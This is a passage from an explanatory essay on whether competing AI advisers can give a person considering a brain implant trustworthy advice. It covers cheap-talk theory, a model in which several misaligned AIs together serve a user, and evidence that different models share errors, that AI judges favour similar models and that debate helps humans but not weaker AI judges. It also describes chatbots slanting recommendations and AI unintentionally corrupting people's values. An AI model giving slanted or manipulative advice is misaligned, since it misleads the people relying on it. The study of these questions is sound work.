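Competition between advisers can substitute for a patient's own knowledge and scepticism if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whatever one wants to hide, another wants to show her. It can also do this when the decision-maker wants to serve the advisers' welfare, as a court dividing an estate between relatives might, but that isn't a patient's aim. In other situations, she needs both competing advisers and a good deal of scepticism.

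Infection rates and recall scores fit this model fairly well if somebody publishes the data, but a prediction that she will be glad to remember more of her childhood does not.

### Claims she has to take on trust

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that in this situation, a single expert whose goals differ from the listener's won't reveal everything it knows.

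In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) let the listener consult two such experts in turn. Suppose she asks how strongly the implant should stimulate her brain. If both advisers want a higher setting than would be best for her, she never gains from consulting both. If one wants a higher setting and the other a lower one, she always gains from consulting both, although one report from each won't reveal everything. An extended debate can reveal everything if the advisers can rebut each other. She could try something like this by showing each AI the others' answers and asking for a reply.

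Two advisers with the same bias can sometimes be useful if neither sees the other's report before answering. Suppose the right setting for an upgrade is 5, both advisers want a higher one, and the person asking uses the lower of their two numbers. If one adviser reports 5, the other gains nothing by reporting 7 and loses by reporting 4, so neither gains by lying when the other is honest.

However, a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) showed that arrangements like this fail if advisers can make even very rare mistakes. An adviser loses nothing by exaggerating when its rival has reported the right setting, and gains when the rival has mistakenly reported 8, so both advisers exaggerate.

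Decisions with several dimensions are more promising. Battaglini (2002) found that in such cases two or more experts can typically reveal everything they know, however much their interests conflict with the listener's. Suppose the implant has two settings, the strength of stimulation and the hours of use per day. One adviser wants too much strength and the other wants too many hours, but each is neutral about the other setting. If she asks each adviser about the setting on which it is neutral, neither has a reason to lie.

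The method also works if both advisers are biased on both settings, as long as their biases point in different directions. For example, one adviser might favour two more notches of strength and one more hour than is best for her. She could ask it only about trades in which each extra notch comes with two fewer hours. These trades form a line at right angles to the adviser's bias, so the point it favours on that line is also the best one for her. The method fails if the two biases lie along the same line, whether they point the same way or in opposite ways.

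Battaglini's real-world example is the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act. Environmentalists told Congress about health and pollution, the car industry told it about unemployment, and Congress learned a good deal from both, although each side was heavily biased.

His result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that both experts know the truth exactly, that the listener knows which way each one leans, and that the right settings could be any number, whereas a real device has a maximum. The woman might still use the idea by asking the booster which hospital has the best surgeons. But the booster isn't neutral on whether to have the implant at all, so she needs to ask somebody else about that.

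### When extra advisers don't help

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that people can receive either more or less information from competing rivals than from the same rivals acting together. Whatever their goals, competing rivals are certain to reveal at least as much only if each can add information without the others' help.

Suppose one adviser has the woman's brain scan, another has the implant's wiring diagram, and both are needed to tell whether the implant would suit her. Even if both advisers would like her to know, and would tell her if they acted as one, each may keep quiet because neither gains anything by publishing only half of the evidence.

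The number of rivals matters too. *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models competitors that each reveal information about the quality of their own proposal. Each reveals more as the number of competitors grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many competitors. In a 2021 laboratory experiment, also called *Competition in Persuasion*, two senders revealed more than a single sender did and left the receiver better off, but they still didn't reveal everything.

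Extra advisers can even do harm. The economist Mark Thordal-Le Quement modelled a person who pays for each consultation and can't tell honest experts from those who want to push her choice upwards. The biased experts imitate the honest ones so that she'll stop consulting others. He found that she can end up worse off if there are more experts, if experts become more trustworthy, or if consulting them gets cheaper.

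### Can misaligned advisers add up to an aligned one?

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this kind of theory to AI. They ask when several misaligned AI systems can serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned system would. The user in their model is called Alice, and the advisers are all called Bob. The game goes as follows:

1. Each developer fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its AI will reply at any point in any conversation.
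2. Alice sees the rules and decides how to question the AIs.
3. A case comes up. Alice observes some facts about it, and the AIs observe others.
4. Alice talks to each AI privately for a set number of rounds.
5. She updates her beliefs and acts. What she and the developers get depends on her action and on the true state of the world.

Each developer chooses its rule knowing that the others are choosing theirs. Collina and colleagues study the equilibria of this game, which are the combinations of rules in which no developer could gain by changing only its own. The players could also be AI systems that help train other AIs.

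The central condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to Alice's own:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c ≈ Alice's utility

Each U is the value that one adviser puts on each action in each state of the world. The weights add up to 1 and none is negative, and *c* is a constant. The two sides must never differ by more than a number called ε.

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the advisers' goals. With three advisers, it can be pictured as a triangle with one adviser at each corner. Alice can be far from every corner and still be inside the triangle, and nobody needs to know the weights.

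### The condition applied to the implant

Give the woman a second adviser, the critic, which values her benefit minus twice the maker's profit. The table shows what each result is worth to everyone:

| | Her benefit | Booster | Critic | Average of booster and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts and it suits her | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| She accepts and it doesn't suit her | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
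| She declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The booster's goal always favors accepting and the critic's always favors declining, so neither would be a good adviser alone. But the average of their goals equals her own interest, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

Suppose the booster slants its recommendations as before, and the critic tells her nothing useful. She accepts 60% of the time, and the critic's average result is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−3) = −1.2. If the critic told her the truth, she would accept only when the implant suited her, and its average result would improve to −0.3, so the critic has a reason to expose the unsuitable cases.

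If she hears so little that she always declines, the booster gets 0, but it could get 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 by telling her the truth. Whenever she makes mistakes, at least one of the two gains by correcting them.

The general proof is nearly as short. In an equilibrium, no adviser would gain if one of them switched to the advice a perfectly aligned adviser would give, so the weighted average of their results wouldn't rise. That average is within ε of Alice's own result both before and after the switch, so perfectly aligned advice would improve her result by at most 2ε.

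The condition fails if all the advisers favour the maker. Suppose one adviser values her benefit plus twice the maker's profit, another adds three times the profit, and a third adds five times. Any weighted average of these includes at least twice the profit, so none matches her interests. All three could give the booster's slanted recommendations to the same patients, and none would gain by revealing more. A thousand such advisers would be no better than one. Adding a single critic would let a weighted average match her interests again, so having an adviser with opposed interests should matter much more to her than having many advisers.

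Rival makers are a less reliable source of opposition than they seem. Collina and colleagues describe a doctor who consults AI models that each favour one company's drugs. If every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel, because each drug has only one manufacturer. This works if the patient is certain to take one of the drugs.

If she could also choose neither implant, the advisers' biases would no longer fully cancel. Suppose two advisers each value her benefit plus twice their own maker's profit. On average, they value her benefit plus 1 if she buys either implant, which leaves a bias towards buying one. With ten makers, this average bias would be only 0.2, so more competitors would help here.

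### Three results about Alice

The argument about switching advisers is the first of three main results. It assumes that Alice reasons perfectly and that an aligned adviser could lead her to the best action available.

In the second result, Alice reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the better option, but sometimes picks a worse one. The result requires her information and the advisers' to overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. Her unreliability adds to the 2ε loss, but the addition can be small. With two options and a reliability parameter of 50, it is at most ln 2 ÷ 50, or about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

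She also loses something through imperfect communication, and the guarantee on that loss is much weaker. According to the formulas, it takes about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee 99% certainty that Alice's estimate of each option's value is within 0.1 of the best possible estimate. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

In the third and most practical result, Alice tests all the advisers and then deals only with the one that serves her best, as a hospital might sign a contract with one AI company after a trial period. She again does at least as well as she would with an aligned adviser, minus 2ε, but this time the result needs no assumptions about how information is distributed. A developer that isn't chosen still cares what she does, so it may offer better advice in order to be chosen instead.

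All three results depend on advisers that take their rivals into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each advise a judge as if the other didn't exist. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and her interests are the sum of the two lawyers' interests. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer presents half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge averages 5/3, the same as if she had ignored both lawyers and always convicted. She would get 2 if she knew the truth.

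Developers could also meet the condition without opposed interests if they all aim at what Alice wants and miss in different random directions, so that their errors average out. With two options and ten possible states of the world, the formula for this case requires 335 independently trained advisers for 95% confidence that their simple average is within 0.1 of Alice's goals. A smaller number might be enough in practice, but the world has far fewer than 335 leading AI developers, and the ones it has may make many of the same errors.

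### Tests of the theory

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a weighted average of AI systems can match someone's values better than any single system. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios and treated its ratings as Alice's. They then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create 100 advisers. The mean squared error of the best weighted average was about 52% lower than that of the best single adviser.

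For films, Alice's values were average human ratings, and the best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%. The researchers found the same pattern with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films. They also compared how individual Americans and nine language models answered opinion surveys. The best combination of models, with weights that didn't have to add up to 1, consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did.

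The moral test is the weakest evidence, because Alice was a language model and the advisers were paraphrases of her, so it isn't surprising that they surrounded her. The tests with human data are more convincing, but they also measure average error, whereas ε is the worst-case error. A combination could match a woman's opinions on most questions and still be badly wrong about whether she should have an implant. A simple average of all the advisers also did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. The woman therefore shouldn't expect a vote among her advisers to give her the benefit of the theory.

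A second set of experiments used small tables of payoffs to simulate the game in which Alice picks one adviser, with up to six to choose from. Alice always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and usually better. In most cases, going from one adviser to two made a significant difference. This is encouraging for a world with only a few powerful AIs. But the simulations represented advisers as rows of numbers, assumed they played perfectly, and didn't test whether a language model could be trained to find these strategies.

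### Which way do real AI developers lean?

OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs gives it a reason to favour brain-computer interfaces. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* cites reports that the round valued the start-up at roughly $850 million. Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, writes that OpenAI invested the most, although OpenAI's announcement gave no financial terms.

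Elon Musk has interests on both sides too, since his companies make the Neuralink implant and the Grok chatbot. ICAI's *Sam Altman's Secret Startup "Merge Labs" Aims to Connect the Human Brain* describes Merge as a direct competitor to Neuralink, because it hopes to connect brains to computers with ultrasound instead of open-skull surgery. If ChatGPT favoured Merge and Grok favoured Neuralink, someone who asked both about the risks of surgery might learn a lot about each device from the rival's chatbot. But both would still favour her getting some kind of brain-computer interface, as in the example of the two rival makers. There is no evidence that either chatbot has such a bias.

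AI developers may share an interest in these devices even if they own no part of the companies that make them. OpenAI expects brain-computer interfaces to give people a natural way to interact with AI, and says the devices will benefit from AI operating systems that can interpret a person's intent. Any developer could hope to supply that software and earn money from it for as long as the patient kept the device. If every developer wants people to connect their brains to AI, competition between them won't cancel the resulting bias.

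Some developers might instead be biased against upgrades. A company that sells AI assistants for ordinary computers could lose customers to one that sells an implant. A health insurer that has to pay for complications would also have a reason to commission a sceptical adviser. These critics might overstate the dangers, but according to the theory, that doesn't matter as long as somebody else gains from correcting them.

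### What changes when the upgrade is deep and irreversible

The theory assumes that Alice has one fixed set of preferences, but a deep upgrade could change them. Suppose the woman would rate life with the implant at −1 today, but at +1 after living with it for a year. An average of the advisers' goals that exactly matches her present judgement would then differ from her later judgement by 2, and nothing in the theory determines which judgement should count. Advice might also change her preferences before she has any surgery.

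The theory also guarantees only that she will do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. If nobody can tell whether the implant suits her until she has it, that adviser can't either, and she would decline and get 0, just as she would with the booster and the critic. The theorem would still be true but hardly any use to her. This could be the normal situation for a transformative upgrade. Advisers could still help with the surgical risks, about which they have real evidence.

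All the advisers in the model also observe the same facts. In reality, the maker may share its best data only with the booster. The critic would then have nothing to reveal, leaving her with a single biased adviser again.

The advisers are harder to judge when the decision can't be reversed. Collina and colleagues assume that Alice knows how each AI responds in general, partly from how it has treated her and other people in the past. A doctor who prescribes drugs every day can compare advisers over hundreds of patients, but the woman can't repeat her decision. She could use other people's experience, unless she is among the first to get this kind of implant.

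Some assumptions are doubtful for any kind of advice. The equilibrium allows developers to change their rules only one at a time, so it leaves out collusion. It also requires each developer to keep to its rule. Collina and colleagues note that this suits models with fixed weights, but that cheap talk may become a better description as AI systems change more. A developer could, for example, update its model after the woman finished testing it. Alice also stands for all users, but a real user may have unusual values. If the woman cared a lot about keeping the brain she was born with, and every adviser treated this as unimportant, her goals would lie outside the hull even if no adviser had a financial stake.

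### Partial remedies

She could learn things from a reversible first step that no adviser knows. Suppose she can wear a removable version of the device for a month to find out whether the permanent one would suit her, and the money and discomfort involved lower her result by 0.1. Her average result without any advice would be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

She could also use the month to test her advisers, by asking each one beforehand how much her recall would improve. She would learn less from the month about effects that take years to appear, and some upgrades, such as editing an embryo's genes, can't be tried out first. Even a removable device might change what she wants while she is wearing it.

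Other people's trials can provide a track record, which her single decision can't. If the booster follows its slanted policy, the implant will suit only about half of the patients the booster recommends it to. An honest and equally well-informed adviser would be right almost every time. A hundred recorded recommendations would easily be enough to tell the two advisers apart.

For this to work, a neutral body would have to keep the records and measure results by more than patients' satisfaction after surgery. Somebody also has to go first, before there are any records. And if a serious side effect took twenty years to appear, people who waited for the evidence could spend that time competing with colleagues who already had the upgrade.

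An adviser with no stake in the decision would be better still. The woman could pay it the same fee whatever she decided. One such adviser, if well informed, would satisfy the convex hull condition by itself, with a weight of 1. It would need the same data as the booster, so regulators might have to make manufacturers share their trial results with every licensed adviser. An AI developer with nothing to gain from more brain implants might also be hard to find. A public health service could commission its own adviser, though that adviser might then favour whatever saved the service money.

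If advisers without a stake are too rare, regulators could change the incentives of the others. An unsuitable implant is worth 1 to the booster. If the booster's developer had to pay a penalty of 1.5 each time it recommended an implant that turned out not to suit the patient, and the booster's goals reflected that penalty, an unsuitable implant would be worth −0.5. The booster's goals would then favor her declining whenever she should. But a court would have to decide whether the implant had suited her, and the main witness would be the patient herself, whom the implant could have changed.

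## Do today's AI systems give independent second opinions?

An adviser with nothing to gain from the implant can still be wrong about it. The woman might hope that three honest AIs would catch one another's mistakes, but if all three have learned the same mistake, they will all repeat it to her.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a person asks three AIs yes-or-no questions and follows the majority, and each AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. He showed that if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

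If the three AIs share half of their errors, the majority is right about 87% of the time. This assumes that all three are wrong together on 10% of questions and that, on the rest, each is wrong independently with probability 1/9, which keeps each AI's total error rate at 20%. If they share all their errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one AI.

The drop from 90% to 87% is small. But shared errors make a much bigger difference to what she can conclude when all three agree:

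| Errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 52% | 98% |
| Half shared | 87% | 73% | 86% |
| All shared | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Unanimous advice is wrong about once in 65 times if the AIs' errors are independent, but about once in 7 if they share half of their errors. That is a serious difference for someone deciding on brain surgery, and she can't tell from one set of answers which row of the table applies to her. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a unanimously wrong panel looks exactly like a unanimously right one.

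Some disagreement is normal among independent advisers. If 20 of them are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases. If a panel disagrees less often than independent advisers would, even after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, its members probably share errors.

Researchers often express this as an effective number of independent advisers:

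effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of advisers and *r* is the average correlation between two advisers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. When the three AIs share half of their errors, *r* is about 0.44, so they provide about as much information as 1.6 independent advisers. Adding more AIs with the same correlation cannot raise this figure above 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3.

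### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of how often they make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, using the results of 71 models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but these models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

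On a harder exam taken by 349 models, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 42% of the questions they both missed, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer matched on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Exam writers include wrong options that are meant to be tempting, so the questions themselves may explain some of the agreement beyond what random choice would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone and also takes account of the probability each model assigns to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other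 developers in its group. On both exams, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, even after allowing for models that shared a developer or an architecture.

The woman might try to settle a disagreement by asking one AI to mark another's answer. Goel and colleagues found that AI markers favour answers from models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine AI markers in the study showed some of this bias after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

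In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the formula above, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 human readers, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people read in different ways, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

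A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. But a user would need to know beforehand which model was the best. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user without the answer key couldn't have known which one to believe.

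The most relevant test for someone choosing among leading AIs used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had them pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from a general dataset and 300 from a safety dataset. The middle column of this table applies the three-adviser calculation to their average accuracy:

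| Dataset | Average accuracy | Majority, if errors were independent | Actual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Safety | 71% | 80% | 68% |

Asking all three AIs gained about one point on the general questions, but on the safety questions the majority answer did slightly worse than the average single model. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on the general questions, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent advisers. Using models from different companies hardly helped. Across the six leading models in the study, the error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

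Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of advisers, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were wrong much more often. The mixed group of eleven scored 91.5% on the general questions, less than the three leading models alone, though it did better than them on the safety questions, with 71% against 68%. A very different adviser is therefore worth adding only if it is also reasonably accurate.

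### Could the questions be to blame?

AIs might fail together just because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the exam results that Kim and colleagues used, but estimated how hard each question was. Most of the apparent similarity between models then shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the method treats a question as hard if many models get it wrong. If every model had the same blind spot, the method would classify the affected questions as hard and detect no similarity between the models. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this problem with OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data. The models seemed unrelated when compared only with one another, but their similarity appeared once other companies' models were included.

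It makes little difference to the woman which explanation is right. Suppose half of her questions are easy, and all three AIs always answer them correctly. The rest are hard, and each AI gets 60% of those right, independently of the others. Each AI is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 82% of the time, not 90%. The explanation matters more when she looks for a remedy, because an AI with different training could help with a shared blind spot but might be no better at a question that is simply hard.

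Faulty answer keys may also make AIs' errors look more correlated than they are. If the key is wrong, every AI that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose 4% of the answers in a yes-or-no test key are wrong, and each AI has a measured accuracy of 92%. Even if their real errors were completely independent, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.43. This could explain part of the similarity between leading models in particular, because they make few real errors, so faulty keys account for a larger share of their measured ones.

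Mistakes in the answer key and hard questions don't seem to fully explain why models' errors are correlated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.8. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions barely changed the average error. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the small models' results to measure it, and the correlation between leading models on the general questions was still 0.47.

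More capable models probably make more similar mistakes, though it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the tests used to measure it. It still makes sense to prefer them as advisers because they make far fewer mistakes. But when one leading AI is wrong, the others are less likely to notice than they would be if their mistakes were independent.

### Forecasts and open-ended questions

Forecasting questions are closer than exam questions to "Will I be glad I had this done?", since nobody knows the answer at the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

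The comparison probably exaggerates how alike the AIs are. Two forecasters who say 50% for every event make identical errors, even though neither has copied the other and 50% may be the most sensible answer. The human range also comes from earlier research, which may have used more predictable questions. Still, if she asks three AIs to predict her satisfaction, she should expect similar numbers, and the similarity should not reassure her much.

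Many of her questions, such as what to consider before the operation, won't have a single answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

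Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request use similar words. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs they had judged to express different ideas still scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither team collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models and found the river in about 80% of the metaphors, along with a long list of rarer ideas. Changing the instructions reliably made the responses more varied. The woman could therefore ask each AI for considerations that people usually overlook, though more varied considerations wouldn't necessarily be good ones.

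### Why the models resemble one another

The most obvious cause is shared training data. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, including medical papers and guidelines. If an early trial of the implant understated its complications, three AIs could all repeat the error without copying one another.

AIs may also learn from one another's writing. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason companies' models are similar, but can't confirm it because the companies keep their training details secret. According to research reviewed in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), training on AI-generated text makes a model's output less varied, and people who use AI start to write more alike. Their writing may then become training data for the next generation of models.

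Developers also use similar training methods. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. *Narrowing the Horizon* reports that researchers have most consistently attributed uniform output to this stage, called post-training. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

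Uniform output doesn't necessarily mean shared mistakes, however. When Hossain and colleagues tested one common post-training method on three small models, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That method alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the high correlation found among leading models, though a much larger training run might have a different effect.

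These causes weaken the case that many AIs will keep one another honest. Rival projects stay close in capability partly because ideas leak and laboratories copy what works, but this copying also makes their AIs less useful as second opinions. If the projects diverged, their advice might become more independent, but one of them would also be more likely to gain a dangerous lead.

### When two AIs argue opposite sides

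If the AIs don't disagree on their own, the woman can ask one to argue for the implant and another to argue against it. Researchers call this debate, and they usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views and people sceptical of the scientific consensus judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single consultant. Allowing for the different starting points, debate's advantage over consultancy was about eight percentage points. Judges were still wrong about 30% of the time after a debate.

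Debate may help less if a person hands the final judgement to another AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that AI judges' accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate and from 84% to 77% after consultancy, though the fall after debate could have been due to chance.

Debate also tended to reinforce the AI judges' existing beliefs. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges that started with a sound belief, but fell from 13% to 8% among those that started with a mistaken one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% in the first group and raising it from 11% to 21% in the second. One persistent adviser might therefore help a badly mistaken AI judge more than a balanced argument would.

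Work on this comparison began in 2023, when researchers tested debate against a consultant told to argue for the correct answer only half of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews the early experiments. In 2024, one team found that stronger AI consultants got judges to agree with them more often and made the judges less accurate. Another team tried "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer, and found it the strongest alternative to debate that they tested. This suggests that part of debate's benefit may come from hearing both cases, which is easy to arrange with two chatbots.

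Assigning two AIs opposite sides guarantees that one of them will argue for the truth, but that AI may not have the evidence to do it well. If both have learned the same wrong complication rate, the one arguing against the implant will probably use that rate too.

### How people respond to several AIs

A second opinion can help only if people use it sensibly. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs on three tasks. People made better decisions with small panels than with a single AI, but larger panels didn't improve their decisions further. When most of the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement left people confused about how much to trust any of them.

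*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomised experiments in which always showing people a second opinion made them less likely to follow the first AI when it was wrong, but more likely to reject it when it was right. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from other people or another AI. In some cases, letting people request a second opinion instead made them less likely to follow wrong advice without making them more likely to reject correct advice.

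These experiments suggest that a dissenting adviser is useful even if it isn't especially accurate, because it prompts people to think again. They also suggest a danger with today's AIs, because people trust agreement most when it is nearly unanimous, and AIs with correlated errors can all give the same wrong answer.

### Several AI opinions in medicine

Choosing between medical treatments is the closest existing parallel to choosing an upgrade. Several studies have given different chatbots the same medical cases and compared their answers with doctors' answers. The studies show whether a patient who consulted several chatbots would get different advice, though not how patients would use it.

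A second AI system sometimes doesn't give an independent opinion. *The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients* reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek almost always gave the same diagnosis for children with rare bone disorders. In the few cases where they differed, neither was consistently better, so consulting both would have added little.

The chatbots tend to do best on cases where experts already agree, which is where doctors least need a second opinion. In *Management of Dupuytren's Disease*, five chatbots recommended treatments for cases of a hand condition that three surgeons had also assessed. The best two were right in at least 90% of the cases on which the surgeons agreed. All five did worse where the surgeons disagreed, and one fell to 35%. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* describes the same pattern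 for early breast cancer, where the models' answers converge when expert opinion is settled but can vary widely when it isn't. It also warns that raw agreement can mislead, because the models agreed most often on yes-or-no questions, but no more often than they would have by guessing.

When chatbots give different answers, a patient can at least see that the question is open, but a shared leaning is harder to spot. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with a team of specialists deciding whether to treat brain aneurysms that had not burst. The chatbots matched the team in 72% to 80% of cases. ChatGPT recommended treatment too often however the researchers worded the case. Gemini did so when they wrote about the patient in the third person, but not in the first person. Claude had no significant leaning either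 way.

In the theory of competing advisers, biased advisers are most useful when their biases point in opposite directions. No chatbot leaned significantly towards too little treatment, so none offset ChatGPT's bias towards too much. Claude would have given a useful second opinion, but if a patient had asked only ChatGPT and Gemini, and described herself to both in the third person, both might have recommended an operation that specialists would have advised against. It isn't known whether chatbots similarly favour brain implants.

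Some medical systems combine several AI agents that discuss a case before answering. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends counting a later agent's agreement as support only if that agent has gone back to the original evidence and added or challenged something. A label such as "radiologist" shouldn't make an agent's answer more credible. If the agents still contradict one another at the end, the doctor should see the conflict. The woman could apply this to her own advisers by giving each one her scans and asking for its opinion before it sees the others' answers.

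### Questions without an answer key

All these measures of error need a right answer to compare against. Sasahara and colleagues restrict their model to questions that have one, such as whether two drugs interact, and not questions such as whether a policy is fair. Whether the woman would be better off with a memory implant that changes what she cares about may be more like the question of fairness. If so, nobody can calculate how often the AIs are wrong about it, how many of their errors they share, or whether a debate between them would bring her closer to the truth.

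Different AI systems might agree with one another even when they disagree with human experts. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaMA on 44 cases about patients' autonomy, including refusals of treatment and doubts about a patient's capacity to consent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the three AIs scored 0.73 with one another, and the physicians on the panel scored 0.77 with one another. But the AIs scored only 0, 0.14 and 0.32 against the physicians' consensus.

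The three AIs largely agreed with one another, as did the physicians, but the AIs' answers often differed from the physicians'. The physicians' view is not automatically correct, since the cases concern what a doctor owes a patient who disagrees with her. After the researchers worked to align the AIs with the panel, the AIs' scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. An AI's opinion on such matters evidently depends a good deal on whose judgement its developers choose as the standard.

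With a deep upgrade, there may also be no relevant experience for the AIs to learn from. Nobody has written about living for twenty years with an implant that doesn't yet exist, whereas millions of people have written about having children. Three AIs could only extrapolate from other devices and other people's lives, and they would draw on much the same books and papers.

On questions that do have answers, such as infection rates, the woman can still check whether the three AIs tend to be wrong about the same devices. If all three then predict that she will be happier with the implant, they may agree only because they learned the same idea of happiness.

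## Could advice change the values by which people judge it?

An AI that has learned a mistaken idea of happiness may pass it on to the people it advises. If the woman considering a memory implant talked to her three AIs every day for a year, she might come to want different things from life, and she would then judge their advice by those new wants.

Many of the changes advice makes to people's values are welcome, since people often come to want better things by talking to someone wiser. The worry is value drift, a change in what a person wants that she wouldn't have endorsed beforehand.

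### Two ways AI could corrupt values

Wei Dai, who argued that AIs might merge their goals, has also described two ways in which AI could damage people's values. In the first, an AI does so unintentionally while trying to help. Image classifiers can fail badly on pictures unlike the ones they were trained on, and Dai suspects that people's values similarly lead to sensible judgments only in a small range of familiar situations. A helpful AI could take people outside that range by giving them great power very quickly, or by inventing pleasures much more addictive than video games. In trying to learn what the woman most wants, it could search through thousands of possible lives and find one that appeals to her for bad reasons. If she asked for a moral argument, it might sincerely offer one that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

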